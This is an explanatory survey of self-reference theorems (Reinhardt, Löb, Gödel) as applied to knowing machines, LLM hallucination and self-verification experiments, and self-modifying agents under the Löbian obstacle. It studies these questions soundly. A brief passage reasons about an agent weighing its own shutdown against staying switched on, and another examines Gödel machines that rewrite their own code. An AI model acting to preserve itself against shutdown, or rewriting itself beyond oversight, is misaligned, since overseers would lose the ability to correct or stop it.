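In an appendix, Benacerraf admits that his premises are problematic even without the assumption that the mind is a machine. The problem arises with the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence." If I could prove it, it would be true, and so I could not prove it. Therefore I cannot prove it, but this reasoning proves the sentence. Wolfgang Schwarz raises this paradox as an objection to Gödelian arguments about the mind in general, because they assume that people can reason coherently about what they know. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the paradox also undermines Jaakko Hintikka's standard logic of knowledge if it allows self-referential sentences.

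Epistemic arithmetic (EA), which William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed in the 1980s, avoids the paradox by restricting the grammar. It adds an operator K, for knowledge, to PA. Its axioms for K are the same as those of EAT, the theory Koellner uses, but it leaves out EAT's axioms about truth. K attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, rather than to a number that codes the sentence. The diagonal lemma applies only to properties of codes, so it can't produce "I do not know this sentence".

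To apply this to machines, Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows in this language, for ever and without disturbance. K(A) then means that A is on the list, which involves no assumption about consciousness. The machine is truthful if everything on its list is true. It also has to know logic and PA, and to know whatever follows from what it knows. Two further kinds of self-knowledge are in question:

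- Known truthfulness: for every sentence A, the machine knows K(A) → A.
- Known code: there is a program e such that, for every sentence A, the machine knows that K(A) holds exactly if program e lists A.

A machine can be truthful without knowing that it is. For example, a machine that lists exactly the theorems of PA is truthful, but its list does not include every sentence of the form K(A) → A.

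### Why a machine cannot have both

Reinhardt proved in 1985 that no truthful machine of this kind knows both its own truthfulness and its own code. Alexander's short version of the proof is as follows.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is an arithmetical sentence D that holds exactly if program e does not list D.
2. The machine is program e, so K(D) holds exactly if program e lists D.
3. What the machine knows is true, so K(D) → D.
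4. Suppose D is false. Then program e lists D by line 1, so K(D) holds by line 2, and D is true by line 3. This is a contradiction, so D is true.
5. The machine knows lines 1 to 3 and can reason as in line 4, so it knows D.
6. By line 2, program e lists D, and by line 1, D is false. This contradicts line 4.

The paradox returns when a machine knows its own code. "Program e lists A" is a statement about numbers, so the diagonal lemma applies to it, and a machine that knows it is program e can translate the result into a statement about its own knowledge. The argument uses the machine's knowledge that it is truthful only at line 5. Without that knowledge, a truthful machine never reaches D, so there is no contradiction.

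Reinhardt's original result doesn't require the machine to know its whole code. Aldini, Fano and Graziani (2015), in *A note on knowing machines*, prove it with the formula "program x does not list the number x". Suppose the machine knew that a particular program e lists exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows this formula to hold. Substituting e for x, the machine would then know that it knows "program e does not list e" if and only if that sentence is false. A contradiction follows much as before. So a machine that knows it is truthful can't identify a program even for this small part of its knowledge.

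### Knowing that one is some machine

A machine might know that some program lists its knowledge without knowing this of any particular program, just as a person can know that some lottery ticket will win without knowing which one. Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know its own truthfulness, and Carlson (2000) proved this in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. Applying the result to the debate about minds, Koellner concludes that the principles of EAT do not even rule out that an idealised mathematician *knows* that some machine matches its abilities.

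The proof was hard and required a detailed analysis of infinite ordinals. Carlson replaced K with a series of operators, each standing for knowledge at a certain stage and able to refer only to knowledge at earlier stages, then showed that the result carries over to a single K. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) traces the difficulty to the scope of the machine's knowledge of its own truthfulness. Alexander later proved a weaker version by elementary methods in *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013).

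### A machine that knows its own code

The opposite trade is also possible. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs an example. For each number n, take the theory whose axioms are those of arithmetic, the principles of deduction for K, and the statement "I am program n". A program can list the theorems of this theory. For most n, that program behaves quite differently from program n, so the statement "I am program n" is false of it. But Kleene's recursion theorem, the general result behind programs that print their own text, guarantees that for some number e the two programs list exactly the same sentences. The statement "I am program e" is then true of the machine that lists the theorems, so the machine knows its own code.

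Alexander then checks that every axiom is true if K means "this machine lists". The machine is therefore truthful, but the proof comes from outside the machine.

Because the machine knows its own code, its knowledge is the same thing as provability in a theory it can write down. By Löb's theorem, it therefore knows K(A) → A only for those sentences A that it already knows. It does not even know that it is consistent. Aldini and colleagues point out that such a machine does know itself to be reliable about a sentence H if it knows that H holds exactly if it knows H. But this is Henkin's sentence, which the machine can prove by Löb's theorem, so the exception does not help with any sentence whose truth is in doubt.

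### Machines that build machines

A machine can also know the code of another machine, such as one it has built. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares such parent and child machines using a measure based on ordinals, the numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity.

The measure starts with programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything has rank 0. A program that prints only that program has rank 1, one that prints only the rank-1 program has rank 2, and so on. A program that prints all of these, one after another forever, has rank ω, the first ordinal after all the finite numbers, and a program that prints only that one has rank ω + 1. In general, the rank of a program is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of everything it prints. A program has a rank only if everything it prints has one, so a program that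 prints its own text has none.

A machine's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs it knows to have a rank. Every machine has such a limit, because no program can print all and only the programs that have ranks. If one did, it would have a rank and so would have to print itself, which would give it a rank greater than its own. Alexander calls the score a measure of intelligence, because naming larger ordinals keeps requiring new ideas, but concedes that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name.

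Suppose that a truthful parent builds a truthful child, and knows both the child's code and its truthfulness. The parent can use the child's code to write a program P that prints every program the child would ever declare to have a rank. Because the parent knows that the child is truthful, it knows, without running the child's code, that everything P prints has a rank, and hence that P has one. By the definition of rank, P's rank is the child's score. The parent's score is greater than the rank of any program it knows to have one, so it is greater than the child's score.

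*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives the rigorous proof without using a self-referential sentence. Reinhardt's theorem is a special case. A machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, but it can't know that the copy is truthful, because its intelligence score would then have to be greater than itself.

It also follows that a line of machines cannot continue forever if each machine builds the next and knows its successor's code and truthfulness. The machines' ordinal scores would fall with each generation, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. A decreasing sequence that starts at ω must next drop to a finite number, and from a million, for example, it can take at most a million more steps. Because that first finite number can be arbitrarily large, the theorem sets no bound on how many generations a line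 can last.

Alexander presents this as a reason to doubt that machines could keep designing more intelligent machines, but the theorem limits what a parent can know about its child, not what it can build. A machine that knows only PA can write a program that lists the theorems of ZFC. If ZFC is sound, the child has the higher score, although the parent doesn't know that the child is truthful. Alexander also notes that a child with a lower score may be faster and better at practical problems. He suggests another way around the theorem, in which two machines each write part of a child and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, although neither knows its full code.

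In Alexander's construction for many machines, every machine knows the exact code of every other, so this knowledge doesn't have to run from parent to child. Each machine knows the truthfulness of only those below it in some ordering. The construction works for suitable orderings with no endless descent.

### What carries over to real systems

The machines in these theorems never know anything false, draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, and have unlimited time. No real system meets any of these conditions. To apply the theorems to real agents, Alexander imagines ordering them to do nothing but state mathematical facts they know, then cutting them off from all outside stimulus. Some might announce that 1 = 0 out of spite, or fall silent. Others might state A and "if A, then B" without ever stating B. Only agents that avoided such failures would have a score, and it would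 hold only for the moment the experiment began. The theorem about parents and children depends on the complete, infinite lists of facts these agents would state, so it has little bearing on systems that work for a limited time.

Reinhardt's argument assumes less about the system. The system needs to make only one short deduction, not every possible one, and it can be fallible. Suppose a fallible system correctly asserts that it is program e, and also asserts that everything it asserts is true. If it follows the argument, it will assert D. Program e then lists D, and because arithmetic can confirm anything a program lists, the system can work this out and assert that D is false. A system that doesn't finish the argument avoids the explicit contradiction, but its assertions still imply one.

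No theorem prevents a program from reading its own source file. But to know its own program, the system must also know that this file is the program that produces its statements, which it would normally learn by observation or from its developers. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, stresses that the result rules out only a proof, with mathematical certainty, that one is a particular machine, and that one could still have very good inductive evidence for it. The theorem still applies if the system then treats "I am program e" as certain, because the deduction doesn't depend on where that premise came from. The system can instead treat the premise as very probable, or it can stop asserting that everything it asserts is true.

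A program meant to check itself usually loses less by giving up the claim that it is truthful than by giving up knowledge of its own code. It can still try to prove from its source code that it never writes outside a certain folder, or that it halts on every input, without assuming that all its conclusions are true. But it cannot prove that every mathematical conclusion it will ever reach is true. Anyone who wants that guarantee has to prove it in a theory other than the program's own, as Alexander did for his machine.

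## Do the theorems apply to a neural network?

The knowing machines of the previous section draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. A large language model instead extends a text by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developers set by training. Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about theories, so anyone who applies them to such a program has to say which theory they mean.

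### What the theory would be

One candidate is the set of sentences the model asserts. Suppose we ask it about every arithmetical sentence that fits into its input and list those it calls true. The list may not contain everything that follows from it, because a model can assert A and "if A, then B" but deny B. It may also contain both a sentence and its negation. We could turn the list into a theory by taking the assertions as axioms, but a single contradiction would make that theory inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem would not apply. If the assertions were consistent and included enough arithmetic, the theorem would show that they leave some sentence unsettled, but not that the model answers any question wrongly.

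A research note, *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, concludes that a language model is not a theory and that its "consistency" has no formal definition. According to the note, the incompleteness theorems apply to a learned system only to the extent that it operates as a theorem prover.

Turing's theorem does not apply directly to a fixed network either. A model that accepts at most 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5000 possible inputs. If it always chooses the most probable next token and its answers have a maximum length, its whole behaviour is a finite table. The table is too large to write out, but any finite set of yes-or-no questions about it is decidable in Turing's sense. This changes if the model can write to an unlimited external memory and run without a time limit. Such a system can in principle carry out any computation, so no single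 program can predict the behaviour of all such systems.

### Prover, user of a prover, or subject of a proof

An AI acts as a prover if it accepts only conclusions that are theorems of some fixed theory T. For example, an agent might take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Gödel's and Löb's theorems therefore apply in full to such an AI.

In most AI mathematics of 2026, a language model writes a proof and a separate program checks it. The incompleteness theorems limit what the checker's theory can prove but don't restrict the model, which can guess, make mistakes, suggest a new axiom or move to a stronger theory. If ZFC is consistent, neither the model nor a human mathematician can prove its consistency within ZFC.

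Finally, an AI can be the program that a proof is about. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a network steering an aircraft never gives a certain command. The relevant theory is then the one the engineer uses for the proof. Turing's and Rice's theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, and Gödel's theorem leaves open the possibility that the engineer's theory can neither prove nor refute a particular true statement about this network.

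One system can combine these roles. A language model could write a proof about its own weights and submit it to a checker. The model would be verifying itself in the everyday sense, but the checker would treat the weights like any other list of numbers. Löb's theorem would restrict only what the checker's theory can prove about its own proofs.

### A ground truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can be free of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models sometimes produce. The paper treats a language model as a program that gives an output for every input, with no limit on its running time. A "ground truth" is a function f that assigns exactly one correct answer to each input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training on examples from f, it gets at least one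 input wrong. The paper constructs an f for which this happens.

1. List the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. This requires that a program can generate them all.
2. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Let f(s₀) be some string other than h₀'s answer to s₀, let f(s₁) be some string other than h₁'s answer to s₁, and continue in this way.
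4. Each model hᵢ is then wrong about sᵢ, so every model on the list hallucinates with respect to f.

The trained models learn from values of f, but the definition is not circular, because one can order the list so that hᵢ was trained only on values of f that come before f(sᵢ). If the definition is changed slightly so that f(sᵢ) differs from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, then each model hₖ is wrong about sₖ and every later input, so it makes infinitely many errors.

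The argument, applied to the training stages of a single model, shows that every model has some ground truth it never learns. Xu and colleagues add as a corollary that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating, so methods such as step-by-step reasoning cannot eliminate hallucination.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a function f constructed to disagree with the listed models. The value f(s₀) is "correct" only because it differs from what h₀ printed. By the same definition, a calculator hallucinates if the ground truth is defined so that 2 + 2 is 5. The function f is also computable, so some program outside the list gets every answer right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that it assumes a ground truth defined outside the listed models. The construction shows that no training procedure can learn every computable function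 from examples, which learning theorists have known since the 1960s. Xu and colleagues extend the result to real models by observing that their formal world is part of the real one. But the answers to real questions don't depend on what a model prints, and the theorem does not show that a given model gets any of them wrong.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the corollary as a reason why external aids are indispensable, since models cannot fully correct themselves. But the construction also applies to a model paired with a second model that criticises it, because the pair is itself a program, and one can construct a ground truth on which it errs. Xu and colleagues exempt models that can consult outside knowledge, because these receive information about f beyond the training examples. Outside knowledge helps because it contains the right answers,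 and a second model without them would be no better than self-checking.

### What remains if a model may say "I don't know"

Each input in this construction has one correct answer, so "I don't know" normally counts as an error. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful counterexample, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

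There is a real limit on how much such a system can answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that always replies with yes, no or "I don't know". Let T be a consistent theory with recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic. No such program can answer yes to every theorem of T and no to every sentence that T refutes. Imamura derives this from a known result of computability theory, but the diagonal lemma also gives a short proof. Suppose a program F could do this, and let D be a sentence that holds exactly if F does not answer yes to D. If F answers yes to D, T can prove this by steps that follow F's run, so T refutes D and F should have answered no. If F gives any other reply, T can prove that too, so T proves D and F should have answered yes.

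An error-free system that always replies must therefore say "I don't know" to infinitely many questions that T settles. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the answers by hand. The theorem does not apply to decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic. It also does not apply to a program that may run forever, since that program can list T's theorems until it finds the sentence or its negation. Imamura points out that the result gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

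In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that a model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs, but observe that those inputs may hardly ever occur. For example, if 0 comes up half the time and each following number is half as likely as the one before, the chance of drawing any of the infinitely many numbers from 20 upwards is about one in a million. They prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, whatever the ground truth. The proof uses a program that memorises its examples, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the inputs. This isn't a practical way to build a model, but it shows that the diagonal argument puts no lower bound on the rate of errors. They also discuss independent sentences, such as the continuum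 hypothesis (a statement about the sizes of infinite sets). If someone asks whether it is true, "ZFC can neither prove nor refute it" is a correct reply.

### Why models hallucinate in practice

Researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues explain such errors statistically, and undecidability can't account for this one because a person's birthday is not an undecidable question.

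Their first result is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them, in the following sense. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and classify a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this classifier is often wrong, the model must often generate errors:

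*error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ*

The fraction is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching actual frequencies, and the usual training objective tends to make it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not learned. For facts of this kind, the error rate of a base model should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If that share is 20%, one should expect hallucinations on at least 20% of such questions. (In an earlier version of the theory, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" was anything that the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate by stating a truth that Wikipedia lacks.)

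Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives at most partial credit, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and earn one for a right answer, so guessing would raise its expected score only if it was more than 90% likely to be right.

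Other hallucinations occur because a model is poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. Changing the model could not remove a limit due to Gödel or Turing.

### Two arguments from logic to learned systems

Some papers apply the incompleteness theorems to AI models more directly. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) considers a series of systems, each of which can solve every task the previous one could. The tasks have fixed probabilities, so the share a system can solve never falls and never exceeds 1. The gains must therefore eventually shrink towards zero. This is true of any quantity that never falls and has an upper limit, and it doesn't show when the slowdown will begin. A system that solves a tenth of all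 tasks could have a successor that solves 99% of them.

In a separate step, Majumdar takes the reasoning component of each system, "viewed as a formal theory", and assumes that this theory Tₙ is consistent, has recognisable axioms and contains enough arithmetic. Majumdar uses this assumption to apply a theorem about theories to learned systems, but gives no reason to think that a neural network contains such a theory.

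Even with that assumption, the main conclusion does not follow. By Rosser's version of the first theorem, Tₙ leaves some sentence unsettled. Majumdar infers that the system cannot settle it either, because everything Tₙ settles is among the tasks the system solves. But this shows only that the system settles at least as much as Tₙ. It might settle the sentence by some other means, such as a proof in a stronger theory. The next system's theory might also include the sentence as an axiom, so no single sentence has to remain unsettled throughout the series. A system that accepts only what Tₙ proves does have the limits of Tₙ.

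*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines incompleteness with a real limit on prediction that comes from chaos rather than logic. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error ε in the starting data grows roughly like e^(λt), where λ is a positive constant and t is time. Predictions therefore stay within a tolerance δ for at most about (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε), where C is another constant. Measuring ten times more precisely extends this time by only a fixed (ln 10)/λ.

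Ganguly then argues that an agent cannot determine its own prediction horizon. The argument assumes that the agent's reasoning is a consistent theory R. The claim that the agent's predictions stay accurate has the form of a Π1 sentence, and R cannot prove its own consistency, so Ganguly concludes that R is not guaranteed to be able to verify such claims. But Con(R) is only one Π1 sentence, and R may prove others. PA, for example, does not prove Con(PA) but does prove the Π1 sentence that x + y = y + x for all numbers. Showing that a particular claim about a predictor is independent of R therefore takes a separate proof. Turing's theorem does show that no single program can tell, for every simulated environment and every predictor, whether the predictions will ever go wrong, but an agent may still be able to work out its horizon in its actual environment.

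Ganguly suggests that the paper's result may help explain why self-verification and long chains of reasoning "inevitably degrade", but calls the application to language models illustrative rather than empirical. The incompleteness theorems concern what a theory can and cannot prove. They don't imply that errors become more frequent as an argument gets longer.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) makes a related mistake. It counts language models among "finite syntactic systems," which it says must each have a theorem they cannot produce. Buono treats it as decidable whether such a system can derive a given sentence, because a program can list all derivations. The program will find a derivation if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end.

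### Experiments on models that check their own answers

Language models often fail to notice their own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a lack of knowledge explains this, using 14 open-source models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. He placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, with everything else unchanged. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. On average, the models' success rate at correcting errors was 64.5% lower when the error appeared as their own.

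Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui traces the gap to training data. In the ordinary datasets he examined, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while in two large datasets written by reasoning models it contains 30 to 170 of them. The gap explains only part of the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made unprompted and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Missing knowledge may well explain the rest.

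Stronger models differ in how well they find their own errors compared with other models' errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and each other's solutions to difficult mathematical problems. Gemini was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two. GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to catch, so it was better at finding its own errors than Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4 marked almost everything as correct, whichever model had written it.

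In a larger experiment, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, gave six fairly small models questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged the proposed answers in a fresh session, without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model judging it had also written it. Even after five rounds of feedback, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the model's approval.

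Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much either, because in 79.0% of cases it repeated the same error or a compatible one. A more specific check worked better, reducing the number of wrong answers the model accepted even though the same model carried out every step. The model first named a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and finally gave a verdict.

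Developers can also train models directly to check their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions did about as well on six benchmarks as models trained only to produce solutions, and sometimes better. They also used much shorter reasoning.

The most capable systems also fall short at tasks other than checking themselves. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met those standards, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. These tasks do not require formal proofs, so limits on provability do not explain the result.

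Incompleteness does not explain the failures of self-checking either. The checks the models got wrong were finite and mostly short, such as redoing a sum or looking again at an image. The results also changed with the wording of the request, the apparent author of the error and the training data, whereas a sentence independent of a theory stays independent however one asks about it. In a failure due to incompleteness, a model would keep searching for a proof of some true sentence, and the checker would reject every attempt because its theory contains no such proof.

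## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not approve its equal?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply in full to a program that accepts only what a fixed theory proves. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how such a program could decide whether to build another program like itself. The natural argument for building it is that the successor will also act only on proofs, so whatever it does will be right. Löb's theorem prevents the program from making this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

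An AI that improved itself in many small steps would face this decision at every step, even when it changed nothing. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains that an agent that regards itself as part of the world has to treat its future versions like any other part of it. Leaving its code alone is then one more choice about which program will act next. If the agent cannot prove that an identical copy would do good, it cannot prove that it would do good itself by staying switched on, so it has no proven reason to refuse ten dollars for shutting down permanently.

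### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple agent of this kind. It has a fallback action that its designers consider harmless, such as doing nothing. It also has a suggester, which may be very clever but nobody has to trust. The suggester proposes an action and supplies a proof, in a theory T such as ZFC, that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback if it isn't.

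In an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, two memory registers should hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12, which are 2 and 6. Fallenstein and Soares measure utility from 0 to 1, so let a right pair be worth 1, a wrong pair 0, and empty registers, the fallback, ½. If the suggester proposes 2 and 6, the proof is short. Since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, the pair is worth 1, which is more than ½. If it proposes 3 and 5, the product is 15, so as long as T is consistent, there is no valid proof that the pair is worth more than ½, and the registers stay empty.

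The designers can easily justify this agent. It takes either the fallback or an action that T proves to be at least as good, so if what T proves is true, the agent never does worse than the fallback.

### The step that Löb's theorem forbids

Suppose that the agent, now the parent, considers building a child to fill the registers. The child uses the same theory T, the same proof checker and the same fallback, but has a better suggester. Building it costs nothing. Before the parent can go ahead, it needs a proof in T that building the child is at least as good as leaving the registers empty. It could try to repeat its designers' reasoning:

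1. The child will either leave the registers empty or write a pair for which T proves "this pair is worth at least as much as empty registers".
2. If T proves this about a pair, then it is true.
3. So whatever the child does is worth at least as much as empty registers.
4. So building the child is worth at least as much as leaving the registers empty.

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the child's code, and lines 3 and 4 follow from the first two. Line 2 is part of the soundness schema, which has one instance for each pair of numbers. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance only if it already proves that the pair is worth at least as much as empty registers. T proves this for 2 and 6. The claim is false for 3 and 5, so T cannot prove it unless T is inconsistent.

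T can prove that 3 and 5 are worth less than empty registers, so the instance for 3 and 5, like the one for 0 = 1, amounts to Con(T), which T cannot prove. So although the parent can calculate that 3 × 5 is 15, it cannot prove even that the child will never find a proof that 3 × 5 is 12.

Fallenstein and Soares reach the same result for agents with any finite set of observations and actions. Their argument for a parent agent approving a child agent needs two facts about the world: the action installs the child, and the child's fallback is at least as good as the parent's. It also needs the parent's theory to prove the soundness schema for the child's theory, which says that for every number n, if the child's theory proves φ(n), then φ(n). If both agents use the same theory T, Löb's theorem implies that T proves every possible action to be at least as good as the fallback. The fallback would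 then be the worst policy available, contrary to its designers' intent.

### Proofs in hand and proofs still to come

The parent can still use any proof that it has. If it has a proof in T that writing 2 and 6 is a good idea, that claim is itself a theorem of T, so the parent can rely on it without any statement about the reliability of T. The same is true of a million proofs, as long as the parent has checked each one.

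The parent can therefore use a suggester much smarter than itself. The child could even be the suggester, if it sent every proof to the parent and waited for approval. The problem arises when the child has to act without the parent, on proofs that do not exist yet. The parent then needs line 2, a general statement about everything the child might prove.

The registers example is small enough that the parent could avoid line 2 by running the child's suggester itself. If the suggester proposes 2 and 6, the parent can prove that the child will write those numbers and that they are correct. Löb's theorem rules out one general argument for approving a child, but a particular child may still be provably safe for some other reason. Running the suggester, though, means doing the child's work in advance, so the parent could just fill in the registers itself.

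A parent cannot take this detour if its child is more intelligent than it is. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent that could predict in detail what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The child will also make observations that the parent has not made, and there may be far too many possible observations to check one by one. The parent therefore has to judge the child by the rule the child follows, without knowing what it will do.

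### Adding the missing step as an axiom

Giving the agent line 2 as an axiom would not solve the problem. The diagonal lemma lets us write down a theory that extends ZFC and contains the soundness schema for itself, but as Fallenstein and Soares point out, such a theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. An agent using it could find a valid proof for any action.

They also describe a failure that requires no logic to understand. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each moment it can press the button, or do nothing and be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons: "If I don't press the button now, then at the next moment I will either press it or have found an argument that it will get pressed later. Either way it will get pressed, so I can wait." The agent reasons this way at every moment, so it never presses the button.

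Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The agent went wrong by trusting its future reasoning, which consisted only of trusting still later reasoning. An agent that uses ZFC cannot make this argument, because it cannot prove that its later self will be right, so it presses the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle prevents the mistake here, and any method of removing the obstacle has to prevent it another way. Almost the same paradox arises for a system that uses probabilities instead of formal proofs.

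### Successors with ever weaker theories

By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory T cannot prove its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can prove the schema for a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares describe a solution from the 2013 paper that uses this fact. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, let T₂ be T₁ plus the schema for T₁, and so on. All these theories are consistent, given a standard assumption about very large infinite sets.

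An agent that uses T₇ can now approve a child that uses T₆. Line 2 becomes "if T₆ proves this about a pair, then it is true", which is an axiom of T₇. The child can approve a grandchild that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh descendant uses T₀. It can still fill in registers, but it cannot use the argument to approve any successor.

Starting with a stronger theory only delays the end of the line. Combining all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on gives a theory, T_ω, that proves the soundness schema for each of them. An agent that uses T_ω can give its child any of these theories, but each later descendant must use a theory with a smaller index than its parent's. Theories beyond T_ω can be labeled with larger ordinals, but each child's label is still smaller than its parent's, so every such line ends for the same reason as Alexander's lines of truthful machines.

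The agent uses up a level each time it relies on this argument, however small the change to its code. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment costs as much as a complete redesign, unless the agent finds some other proof that the change is harmless. (Fallenstein later constructed an endless sequence of theories in which each vouches for the next, but only for claims of a restricted form, and this changes the logic in a way that the simple chain does not.)

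### What a weaker theory can no longer prove

Levels can differ in more than what they can prove about each other, so an agent on a lower level may also be worse at other tasks. Goodstein sequences show this. To construct one, start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also written as sums of powers of 2. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and continue like this.

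Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and grows for an extremely long time, but it also reaches 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. Replacing the base with the infinite ordinal ω at each step turns 4 = 2² into ω^ω, and 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 into the smaller ordinal ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. The ordinals decrease at every step even while the numbers grow, so the sequence has to end.

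Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove, for any particular starting number, that the Goodstein sequence ends. It can also prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. But PA cannot prove the step from "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n ends" to "for every n, the sequence from n ends". That step is an instance of the soundness schema for PA.

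Now suppose a parent uses PA with that schema added, its child uses PA alone, and someone asks for a program that takes any starting number, works through its Goodstein sequence and always stops eventually. The parent can prove that the obvious program does this and will supply it, but the child cannot prove it and will default to doing nothing. If the parent approves the child, it hands over to an agent that rejects a correct action the parent would have taken.

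An agent that descends from T₇ to ZFC loses few theorems it would need for engineering, because ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem and practically all ordinary mathematics. Losing the ability to approve further successors is more serious.

### The Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a self-improving AI that changes itself only on the basis of proofs. Its initial program contains axioms that describe its hardware, the known properties of its environment, its goals and the program itself. The machine spends part of its time on its task and the rest searching for a new piece of code and a proof that running this code now will bring higher utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a pair, it runs the code, which may overwrite any part of the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

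The machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, because otherwise it might accept a small improvement and miss a larger one. Continuing could lead it to any of the other possible rewrites, so the proof takes all of them into account. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its resources and its initial search method.

This theorem assumes that the machine's formal system is consistent (strictly, that it is sound). A person studying the machine from outside can assume this, but the machine has only its own axioms. Fallenstein and Soares show that this restriction causes two problems.

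One problem is the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a Gödel machine considers rewriting itself as another Gödel machine that checks proofs in the same theory. It has to show that the new machine will make only good rewrites, which requires knowing that the theory is reliable. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but then the chain of successors would again be finite.

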